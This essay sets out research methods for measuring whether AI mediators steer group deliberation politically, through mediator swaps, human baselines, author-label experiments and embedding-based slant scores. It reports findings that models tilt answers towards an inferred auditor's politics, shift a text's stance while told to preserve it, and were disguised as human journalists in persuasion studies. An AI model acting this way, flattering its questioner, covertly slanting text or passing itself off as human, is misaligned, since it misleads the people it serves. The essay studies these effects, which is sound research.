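A swap needs two mediators that lean apart on the propositions the groups will rate. A general reputation for being left-wing or right-wing is a poor guide. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found them all clustered on the centre-left. Nine leading models then received the official booklets for 48 real Swiss referendums and had to vote. Here they agreed most with the centrist parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. (The correlation was −0.25, though with only eight models in the analysis it could easily have been something else.)

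Two of the models seemed to lean against change of any kind. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, with little difference between progressive and conservative ones. Such a model might lean against lowering the voting age to 16 and, if it had already been lowered, against raising it back to 18. Answers also varied with language. Across German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers to 98% of the questions and Mistral to only 50%. Researchers should therefore measure a model's lean on the exact proposition under discussion, in the language of the sessions.

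They should also measure each mediator's lean on its actual task. In experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, a model's stated opinion on a topic had a correlation of only 0.41 with the bias it introduced when editing people's posts, so the opinion accounted for about 17% of the variation in that bias. Models even spoke favourably of atheism and then edited posts against it. For a caucus mediator, the better test is to supply sets of written opinions, some balanced and some tilted each way, and see which side its group statements favour. If the system chooses among drafts by a simulated vote, as the Habermas Machine does, the test should use the winning statement, because the vote may have eliminated the most slanted drafts.

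The test opinions need to resemble those that real participants would write. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all leaned left by default but adjusted their answers to whoever seemed to be asking, shifting about eight times as much to the right as to the left. A mediator reads several people's opinions before it writes, and those opinions contain many clues about their politics, so it may lean differently with a mostly conservative group than with a mostly progressive one.

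### Three ways to create a lean

| Method | What stays the same | What may change along with lean |
|---|---|---|
| Different vendors' models | The instructions | Skill, length, tone, willingness to discuss the topic |
| Different prompts for one model | Knowledge and general ability | How openly it argues, how well it follows the mediation instructions |
| Different fine-tuning of one model | The starting model | Style and vocabulary, skills lost in training |

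Comparing different vendors' models is the most realistic method, because organisers have to choose among them. Its results are also the easiest to misread, because the models differ in many ways besides political lean. Parisi and colleagues, for instance, compared three vendors' models as facilitators but did not include a condition without a facilitator. The models may also differ little in lean. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored seven of eight models between 19 and 39. The exception, Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

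Some models avoid taking sides. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election, and GPT's usual response was neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the referendum analysis because it refused 98% of the questions in the main condition, and a model that refuses to discuss a topic can't serve as one side of a swap.

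Using prompts to create the two mediators keeps the underlying model the same, so they should be about equally knowledgeable and fluent. Prompts take little effort to write, and they work on this kind of text. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a range of ideological viewpoints before the editing instructions, the bias moved in the expected direction, and a slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. But a prompt adds to whatever lean the model already has, so opposite instructions may not produce equal and opposite leans, and researchers have to measure both mediators. A model told to favour a side may also start campaigning for it, which an ordinary mediator wouldn't do.

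With fine-tuning, the lean comes from examples instead of an instruction, which is probably closer to how an unintended lean arises. But it is hard to find two sets of examples that differ only in their politics. Speeches from rival parties, for example, also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and how angry they are. It would be safer to write each training example twice, with the same structure and length, and reverse only the side it favours.

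### Matching everything except the lean

Whichever method they use, researchers should give both mediators the same limits on length and number of drafts, as they would in a comparison with humans. Skill is harder to equalise, and differences in skill can affect a group even when both mediators lean the same way. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, assigned 1,475 people to 281 live groups that had to pool scattered information to choose the best city for an event. An LLM facilitator got groups to share more of that information, although this didn't significantly change their final choices. On a question where the facts favour one side, a mediator that draws out more of those facts might well move opinion.

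One partial solution is to choose questions on which the leans are reversed. Suppose mediator A leans further in favour than B on one proposition and further against on another. If steering is equally strong on both, and A also raises agreement with any proposition by a constant amount k, perhaps because it writes more warmly, then

gap on the first question = S + k

gap on the second question = −S + k

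If A's groups finish 0.5 points above B's on the first question and 0.1 below on the second, S is half the difference between the gaps, or 0.3, and k is 0.2. An analyst with only the first question would have estimated S at 0.5. The method removes the part of the skill effect that pushes the same way on every proposition, but some may remain, because a better writer may help whichever side has the better arguments.

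Each group should keep its randomly assigned mediator, with the same lean, to the end. In the Yale experiment, a moderator could be neutral on papers and opinionated on exams. The effects were smaller in the second discussion, and Spada and Vreeland couldn't rule out that the first discussion had affected the second. Each group should count once in the estimate of S. Subtracting the groups' initial ratings, or adjusting for them, makes the estimate more precise.

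### Liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of swap with individuals in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They chose prompts over fine-tuning because prompts need no training data and preserve the model's fluency. Participants knew they would talk to an AI, but the researchers didn't tell them it might be biased.

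In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot and gave their opinion again. Liberals typically support one topic, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law, and conservatives typically support the other, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each biased version moved people compared with the neutral one. Positive figures are shifts to the right.

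| Topic and participants | Liberal version | Conservative version | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

A value of 1.44 means that the odds of shifting at least a given distance to the right were about four times higher (e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). I calculated the last column by subtraction, and it comes closest to S. In every row, people who talked to the conservative version ended up further right than people who talked to the liberal one, whatever their own party.

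In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6 points.

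Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or authority, and found no significant difference between the versions. The versions differed in what they emphasised, with the conservative one talking much more about security. Researchers should hope for this result when they prompt mediators to lean in different directions, because it suggests that the prompts changed the content more than how skilfully the mediators argued.

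These were all one-to-one conversations, though, so the size of the effects can't be carried over to groups. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, which is not how people use a mediator. A group statement also has to include other people's views, which might dilute the model's. But the statement seems to have the whole group's support, which could make a slant more persuasive.

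*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) is a little closer in format, because its 2,004 participants only had to read. They saw mock search results with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary, and their attitudes shifted in the direction of the summary they read. But they read alone, about public issues in general, and the summary wasn't presented as the view of people they had just met.

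### Groups with AI members

None of the group experiments described so far assigned groups to AI mediators that had been measured to lean in opposite directions. No such study seems to exist yet.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which the AI agents were ordinary participants rather than mediators. Each group had 24 members, of whom 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 were AI agents, and had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs, wrote descriptions separately, then saw their partner's description and how similar the two were.

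Chen and colleagues measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were. Compared with the all-human group, consensus was 8% higher with three agents, 23% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with 12. With 18, it recovered to roughly the level seen with three. But the group with three agents settled on comparisons with real things, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 settled on lists of triangles and squares. The strength of the consensus did not reveal that the agents had supplied its content.

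The agents had two advantages. They all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed those descriptions less than people did. When Chen and colleagues repeated the eight-agent condition with a smaller model from the same family, the agents had less influence over the result. Swapping a strong model for a weak one could therefore change the result even if both lean the same way.

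The evidence is weaker than the number of rounds suggests. The tests of who moved towards whom seem to rest on a single group of 24 in each condition, so an unusual group could explain much of the result. All the agents came from one model family, and the task used tangrams, which people don't have strong feelings about. A mediator also influences a group differently, because it addresses every member at once and its influence doesn't depend on outnumbering them.

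### When every model leans the same way

A swap measures only the difference between two mediators. Let μ be the average rating that groups would reach with a fair mediator, c a push that both models share, and a and b the pushes peculiar to each. Then

groups with A finish at μ + c + a

groups with B finish at μ + c + b

and S = a − b

The shared push, c, cancels out. If c is large and a and b are similar, swapping the mediators will make almost no difference, even though both models steer every group.

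Two mediators could easily lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families slanted the posts they edited in largely similar ways, perhaps because their makers train them on much the same internet text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 political issues. In Barmettler's questionnaire data, the leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians agree with members of their own party (92.3% against 88.6%). There was no detectable difference in position between Chinese and Western models, so choosing a model from another country doesn't guarantee an opposite lean.

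The data from Fisher and colleagues may contain an example. On the liberal topics, the liberal version moved people in almost the same way as the neutral one, so a swap between those two would have found no steering. Yet the neutral version had itself moved both parties to the left, and the conservative version produced results far from both. The neutral version had looked safe because it declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. It may still have been fair, since a plain description of an obscure wildlife law might make almost anyone like the law. The experiment had no condition in which people learned about the topic without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the neutral version steered people or informed them fairly.

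Adding a human mediator or a deliberately opposed model can expose a lean that the other models share. Suppose a fair mediator would bring groups to 4.0 on a proposition. In this example, two commercial models, A and B, push groups up by 0.5 and 0.4, and the human mediators are fair on average. Model C, which is A with instructions to lean the other way, pushes groups down by 0.5.

| Mediator | Average final rating | Distance below A |
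|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | – |
| Model B | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Human mediators | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Model C, opposed | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With only the two commercial models, the researchers would find a gap of 0.1 and probably conclude that nothing was wrong. Comparison with the human mediators shows that both models' groups finish high. The results for C, the opposed model, show that changing the mediator's lean can move groups under this procedure. C runs on the same underlying model as A, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the shift.

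C doesn't show where the fair point is. The gap of 1.0 would be the same if A were fair and C pushed people down by one point. Human mediators supply a second reference point, but they might share the models' lean, and then they would also finish at about 4.5 and the shared push would cancel again. So a study should include both human mediators and an opposed model if it can. If it can include only one, the choice depends on the claim. A human arm suits a claim that the AI is no worse than current practice, and an opposed model suits a claim that lean doesn't matter in this procedure.

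### What a strongly biased model can tell us

By telling a model to favour a side, researchers can measure how much steering is possible, but not how much an ordinary deployed model steers. Suppose the statements of two opposed mediators are 2 points apart in the position they express, and their groups finish 1 point apart. If a commercial model's statements are 0.2 points from where its groups' opinions would put them, simple proportion suggests that the model shifts its groups by 0.1 points.

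Assuming that the push is proportional to the slant may overestimate or underestimate it. Readers might notice and resist a heavy slant but fully absorb a slight one, which would make the push 0.2. Or they might ignore such small differences in wording, which would make it zero. The choice of topic adds to the uncertainty, because Fisher and colleagues deliberately picked topics that people knew little about, and it is presumably easier to change someone's mind about the Lacey Act than about abortion.

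So the study needs groups mediated by the deployed model, with its usual instructions, alongside the opposed pair. Researchers could also include mild versions of each lean to see whether the effect grows steadily as the lean gets stronger. A strongly opposed pair is most useful when its groups end up in the same place. If the confidence interval for the difference is narrow, then a slight lean probably has little effect either, unless participants noticed the strong slant and discounted it.

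### Piloting with simulated participants

Five or six conditions with dozens of live groups in each would be expensive. The design could be tried first with language models playing the participants, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten simulated people discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. Their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, started with a standard deviation of 0.47. It fell to 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every participant, but only to 0.36 when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

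They also ran a version in which the simulated people answered the survey repeatedly without reading anything from one another. With Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation still fell from 0.47 to 0.14, about as far as it did with discussion. With GPT-4.1, it rose to 0.60. Researchers who ran a pilot with Claude Opus 5 and no such control would mistake this convergence for an effect of the mediator.

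The models still behaved differently under firmer instructions. When the researchers gave the simulated people strongly committed personalities, all of them stayed on their side when there was no discussion. Once they could talk, 40% of those played by Claude Opus 5 changed sides, while those played by GPT-4.1 stayed in two separate camps. The paper calls this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift". It differs from a shift in the average opinion across many groups, but people running a pilot could easily confuse the two.

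In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 recorded group discussions of a logic puzzle and replaced each participant with a DeepSeek agent that started from that participant's initial answer. The puzzle was to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

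Researchers can't simply subtract the excess, because the error may change direction. A much smaller test used five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a question with no right answer. The simulated students held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the real ones had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but political deliberation is more like that discussion than like a card puzzle.

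Similar wording can also mislead. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi et al. (2026) placed persistently biased agents among neutral ones and found that the group's language could become very similar even where its opinions had moved only moderately. If one model plays both the mediator and the participants, they may share a lean, so the simulated participants could see a slanted statement as fair.

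This kind of pilot is still useful for testing the mediators, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast of how people will react. Researchers can feed simulated opinions to each mediator and check that the opposed versions write opposed statements of matching length, and that neither version refuses a topic or campaigns for its side. They shouldn't use the spread of simulated results to decide how many human groups to recruit. Simulated groups that agree too readily will probably also vary too little, which would make the real study too small.

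## Hiding or varying who is said to have written the statement

People respond to a text's content and to who they think wrote it. Someone who reads that "the group recognises that many 16-year-olds work" may find the point itself convincing. Others may trust the sentence because a computer seems to have no stake in the matter, or distrust it because a computer wrote it. Any gap between human and AI mediators could therefore come from the text or from its stated author.

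### Crossing the text with the label

Researchers can separate the two with four conditions. Half of the groups read statements by a human mediator and half read statements by an AI. Within each half, chance decides whether the researchers tell a group that a person or an AI wrote them. Suppose these are the average final ratings of the proposition that the voting age should be 16:

| | AI label | Human label |
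|---|---|---|
| AI text | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Human text | 4.4 | 4.3 |

With the AI label, groups that read the AI's text finish 0.5 points above groups that read the human's. With the human label the gap is 0.3, so the text effect averages 0.4. Changing the label from human to AI adds 0.3 points for the AI's text and 0.1 for the human's, so the label effect averages 0.2. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Here the AI label adds more points when an AI wrote the text, perhaps because such text sounds stilted when readers think a person wrote it.

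A study that labels every statement truthfully produces only the 4.9 and the 4.3. Their difference of 0.6 combines the effect of the text with the effect of the label, and no later analysis can separate the two.

The full design needs many groups. With 40 groups in each condition and a standard deviation of 0.8 between groups, the text and label effects each have a standard error of about 0.13, and the interaction has a standard error of about 0.25. The study would probably detect the text effect but could easily miss the label effect and the interaction.

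### Cohen and Kugelberg's letter

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. The experiments did not hide or vary the stated author, so every estimate of convergence in the main experiments is for AI text labeled as such.

The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg discussed this in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design choices, such as how it ranks statements, and so thought it more objective than it was. Pearce quotes them in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* as pointing out that different voting rules can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements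 it selects.

*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes "mechanical objectivity" as the absence of personal judgement, where standard rules produce the outcome. The Habermas Machine does count its simulated votes by a fixed rule, but people chose that rule, and a language model wrote the candidate statements with no fixed rule for what to include. A participant who hears "algorithm" and expects mechanical objectivity has misunderstood where judgement enters the process.

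Tessler and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the letter directly, but they discuss some of the same issues in a later essay. They accept that a language model's opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of what it writes. They also say that designers can adjust the counting rule, for example to amplify minority voices, and mention that a predecessor of the machine was tried with rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to counting only the most dissenting member. They more or less concede the point about design choices, but don't address whether participants' trust depended on not knowing about those choices.

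In the original article, Tessler and colleagues mention that some people may object in principle to a computer generating political ideas, which could temper enthusiasm for the approach. An AI label might therefore put some participants off even if it reassures others. An experiment could test Cohen and Kugelberg's concern fairly directly by giving all groups the same AI statements with the same AI label, but first showing a random half of the groups a worked example in which two reasonable voting rules pick different winners. If trust and opinion change were both lower in that half, misplaced faith in the procedure caused some of the opinion change in the other half.

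### Labels that strengthen a message and labels that weaken it

Nobody seems to have run the four-way design on an AI mediator's group statements, so the evidence comes from other tasks. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the fullest version in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from an image-recognition program or from another person, though its source was sometimes mislabelled, and could change their own answer. Each condition had 50 participants.

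| Source and label | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI, labelled AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI, labelled human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human, labelled AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human, labelled human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The label affected participants' willingness to change an answer much more than the real source did. Averaged as in the example above, the label made a difference of about 18 percentage points and the source about 3. The last column shows a slower change, in participants' own answers. They gave these before seeing the other answer, so a rise means they had learned to see faces as sadder. Here the source made a difference of about 3.5 points and the label about 2, though the label's influence grew during the session.

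The AI's answers were also more biased than the humans' (it called 65% of the sets sad and the humans 55%, when the true figure was 50%), so part of the "source" effect comes from the stronger bias. Glickman and Sharot also recruited new participants for the two falsely labelled conditions instead of randomising all four together. Even so, a researcher who measured only whether people changed their answers at the time would have concluded that the content hardly mattered.

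With conspiracy theories, the AI label had the opposite effect. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The prompt was the same either way. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and about 13 with the human one, while it rose by about 1 point among people who chatted about the fire department instead. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, the reverse of what Cohen and Kugelberg feared.

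This is only half of the four-way design, because no human wrote any of the messages. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human, which the sample sizes imply was about a third of the human-label condition. Nobody in the AI-label condition could be excluded for that reason. If the 87 had changed their minds by the same 7 points as people in the AI-label condition, including them would reduce the gap between the labels from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the gap would be under 2 points and hard to distinguish from zero. Ballot and colleagues checked that the excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, and the effect remained after adjusting for gender, which did differ. But people who see through a cover story may well be harder to persuade in general, and none of those variables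 measures that.

Boissin and colleagues had already used much the same set-up on conspiracy theories in general and, according to Ballot and colleagues, found no meaningful difference between the labels. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports a similar result for group discussions. A program checked each discussion of AI in healthcare after two, five and eight minutes and introduced an argument that nobody had made yet. Labelling the program as an AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments.

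A label can also describe the political lean of a statement's source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave 2,144 Americans a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control works as its supporters hope. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 0.93 points among participants who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and by 0.86 when the warning was strengthened with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warnings therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 23% and 28%, respectively.

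Warnings had no effect in the writing-assistant experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. This may be because a suggested sentence doesn't look like an argument, whereas ChatGPT was openly arguing here, which gave people something to resist. A mediator's slant is more like a suggested sentence than an open argument.

Labels are harder to study with a live facilitator because they can change what the facilitator writes. In the transcripts, people who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, so ChatGPT had different messages to answer. Researchers running a live chat can randomise the label and the facilitator, but they can't randomise the conversation that follows. The four-way comparison works in a caucus design because researchers can fix the statement before adding the label.

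### Who turns up

Labels also affect whether people want to join a deliberation and how good they expect it to be. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each respondent read six, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to human moderators. The share willing to take part was 47.4% when the task was attributed to humans and 40.0% when it was attributed to AI. The share expecting a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Among those who turned down at least one AI-run format, the most common reason was distrust or fear of AI (45%).

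Respondents only read descriptions, and people who have tried an AI mediator might feel differently, but those who never sign up don't get to try it. The reluctance was greatest among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it. A study that advertises AI mediation will therefore attract people who are unusually comfortable with it, and may find that the AI label is harmless or even helpful. If the human-mediated groups answered a different advertisement, differences in who signed up would spoil the comparison, so everybody should get the same invitation.

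These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Judging the average mood of twelve faces in half a second has a right answer, and people might reasonably expect a machine to be better at it, but few people think of their views on vaccines that way. It is unclear which of these tasks a group statement about votes at 16 would seem closer to. That may depend on whether participants think the mediator is counting their opinions or interpreting them, so the label effect has to be measured on the task in question.

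### How to tell whether people saw through it

Blinding means keeping participants from knowing whether a human or a model, or which model, wrote a text. Raters who judge the texts need to be blinded too. Blinding often fails because people can tell from the text who or what wrote it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute written debate, without telling them which. Asked afterwards, about three in four of those who had debated GPT-4 identified their opponent correctly, compared with 52% of those who had debated a person, which is about what guessing would achieve.

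Clinical trials have the same trouble when patients guess from side effects that they got the real drug. Bang, Ni and Davis proposed a measure of it in 2004. For each condition separately,

BI = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / number of people asked

The blinding index is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong guesses, divided by the number of people asked, including those who answer "don't know". It is 1 if everybody guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everybody guesses wrong. For example, if 100 people read AI statements under a neutral label, and 50 guess that an AI wrote the text, 20 guess a human and 30 don't know, the index is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3.

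In Salvi and colleagues' study, the blinding index (the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones) is roughly 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for debates with GPT-4 and 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 for debates with people. The two indices have to be read together, because separately they misleadingly suggest that blinding failed badly with GPT-4 and worked almost perfectly with people. Nearly half of the people who debated a human also thought their opponent was an AI, so some of the correct guesses about GPT-4 reflected only a readiness to suspect AI. If everyone always guessed "AI", the index would be 1 for the AI's text and −1 for the human's, although nobody could tell them apart. The share guessing "AI" was about 75% with GPT-4 and 48% with people, and the difference of 27 points measures how much the writing revealed about its source.

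Dropping everyone who guessed correctly, as Ballot and colleagues did with their doubters, is risky. In Salvi and colleagues' study, people who believed they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, but nobody knows whether the belief or the shift came first. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have been impressed by the arguments and concluded that a machine must have written them. In the second case, dropping the people who said "AI" would remove the ones the text had persuaded.

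So the main analysis should keep everyone. Researchers should ask participants to guess who wrote the statement only after the final position rating, since asking earlier would make them wonder about authorship. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people bargained with human opponents who were sometimes labelled as AI, and answered a question about their doubts at the very end. Researchers can also have a separate group of readers guess who wrote the statements before the main study begins. Those guesses can't be influenced by a change in the readers' opinions, and if the readers can spot the AI's text, there is still time to fix it.

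### Making the texts harder to tell apart

The clues to whether a person or a model wrote a statement are mostly stylistic. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 used more analytical language, while the humans wrote longer, more readable text with more "I" and "you". Models usually write more than people do, but GPT-4 had been instructed to write only a sentence or two at a time. Speed is another clue, because a person can't read five opinions and write a paragraph in four seconds.

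Ballot and colleagues had a second copy of the model rewrite each reply to sound human, with the occasional spelling mistake. They also added artificial delays and ran the study only during office hours, when a journalist in training might plausibly be at a desk. They applied the rewriting under both labels, which kept the messages comparable but made them blunter. They acknowledge that the blunter tone may have put off people who expected an AI's usual politeness, and that this might explain part of the AI label's weaker effect.

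Group statements are easier to disguise than conversation. The fixed length and delay that make a human baseline fair also remove two clues to who wrote the statement, and both human and AI mediators can refer to "the group" and avoid "I". An editor who doesn't know the source can correct the spelling and remove headings and lists. A human editor would be better, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models shift a text's stance even when instructed to preserve it. An AI editor could therefore add a slant to the human statements and make the two conditions look alike because of the editing.

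Editing all the statements to the same style also changes what the text effect measures. If AI mediators move groups partly by writing more clearly, the editing removes a real advantage. That is fine in a study of steering, which should control for writing skill, but it would be unfair in a study of which mediator to hire.

### A slanted text with no name on it

Perfect blinding removes only the label effect. The groups led by the two opposed mediators from earlier would still finish at 5 and 3, and S would still be 2 points, even if both mediators signed their statements "Mediator 1" and no participant could guess what they were. In Glickman and Sharot's study, an AI's answers made participants more biased even when they believed the answers came from a person.

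Hiding the author may even increase steering. Ballot and colleagues' participants moved further when they thought they were talking to a person, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's moved further when nobody had raised the subject of bias. If a real assembly will disclose its AI mediator, a blinded study could overestimate how far a slant would push members, or underestimate it if they are inclined to trust machines. Blinding isolates the effect of the words, so a study meant to forecast what will happen in the assembly also needs some groups that see the label the assembly will use.

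An experiment that swaps one AI mediator for another can truthfully label both "AI mediator". Since the label is the same in both conditions, it can't explain a difference in results. Only the model's name has to stay hidden, because a participant who reads "Grok" or "Claude" may have views about that model's politics.

### False labels and neutral ones

The off-diagonal cells of the four-way design require researchers to lie to participants about who wrote the statement, though safeguards can make this more acceptable. Ballot and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies. They instructed the model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked, told everyone the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data. In the bargaining study, the researchers explicitly told participants during the debriefing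 that every player had been human.

These safeguards suit an online experiment better than a citizens' assembly. An assembly chosen by lot to be representative would lose that representativeness if it admitted only people who don't mind deception. Its conclusions may also influence a real decision. A member who learns afterwards that the "journalist" summing up the group's views was a program has good reason to disown the statement, and debriefing may not undo an opinion the member has already formed.

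A neutral label such as "Mediator 1" is not false. Parisi and colleagues used neutral labels for their facilitators. The consent form can explain that a person or an AI will write the statements and that participants will find out which at the end, so they agree to not knowing until then. However, researchers can't detect the label effect with a neutral label. Participants will also guess who wrote the statements, so the blinding index is still needed.

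Researchers can get some of the missing information honestly by randomising when they name the real author, telling half of the groups before they read the statement and the other half after the final rating. If groups that read AI text give it a final rating of 4.9 when they know and 4.7 when they don't, disclosure raised the rating by 0.2 points. This doesn't show how people would react to AI text under a human name, but an honest organiser will never need to know that. The case for false labels is strongest when the topic is trivial and the question is purely psychological, as it was with the faces.

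Whichever label they use, researchers should report how many people in each condition withdrew their data after the debriefing. The people angriest to learn that an AI wrote the statement may be those whose views it changed most, and if they withdraw their ratings, the remaining data will understate the AI's influence.

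## Tracing opinion change to the slant of the mediator's text

Swaps, human baselines and label experiments all need extra groups. Often a study has already finished with a single AI mediator, leaving only the text it wrote and the ratings from before and after deliberation. These records can still provide evidence about steering, because if a mediator steers through its text, groups that read more slanted statements should move further in the direction of the slant. Tessler and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly and did not find it. Their claim that the AI did not cause the opinion shifts rests mainly on this result.

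### Scoring a text from "no" to "yes"

To measure slant, they first had to turn each text into a number. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tessler and colleagues used a model called Sentence-T5, which produces 768 numbers per text. For each question they embedded one sentence that agrees with the proposition ("Yes, I agree. The voting age should be 16") and one that disagrees. The line between the two embeddings is the position axis, and a text's score is how far along the line it falls:

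score = (t − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²

Here t, n and y are the embeddings of the text, the "no" sentence and the "yes" sentence. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The "no" sentence scores 0 and the "yes" sentence 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, with n = (2, 1), y = (4, 5) and t = (4, 2), the score would be (2×2 + 1×4) / (2² + 4²) = 0.4, slightly on the "no" side. Differences perpendicular to the line from n to y, ideally including those in topic and tone, don't affect the score.

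The scores of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their position ratings, which is respectable for such short paragraphs. The two share about 41% of their variation.

Tessler and colleagues then compared the score of each group statement with the group's median opinion score. Their "agree bias" is the fraction of a group's statements that fall on the "agree" side of this median. If a group reads eight statements and six score higher than its median opinion, its agree bias is 0.75. This is a rough measure of slant, because a statement just above the median counts as much as one far above it.

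### Five shifts in the same direction

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited the assembly's 200 members to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, so for information about the issues the members relied mainly on the machine's statements and what they already knew.

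Ratings shifted in a common direction on five of the nine questions:

| Proposition | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% | P < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | P < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | P < 0.05 |

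Opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could easily be due to chance. Tessler and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and the evidence for the last three shifts in the table as marginal. The first two shifts would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine questions.

Four of the five shifts, all except the one on national pride, went towards positions more common on the British left. But all five went towards agreeing with the proposition. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen, so this may be a coincidence. It could also mean that the machine tended to write favourably about whatever proposal it was given, or that the participants became more agreeable. Wording half of the propositions negatively would have helped to separate a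 tendency to favour the proposition from a political lean.

### The case that bias did not cause the shifts

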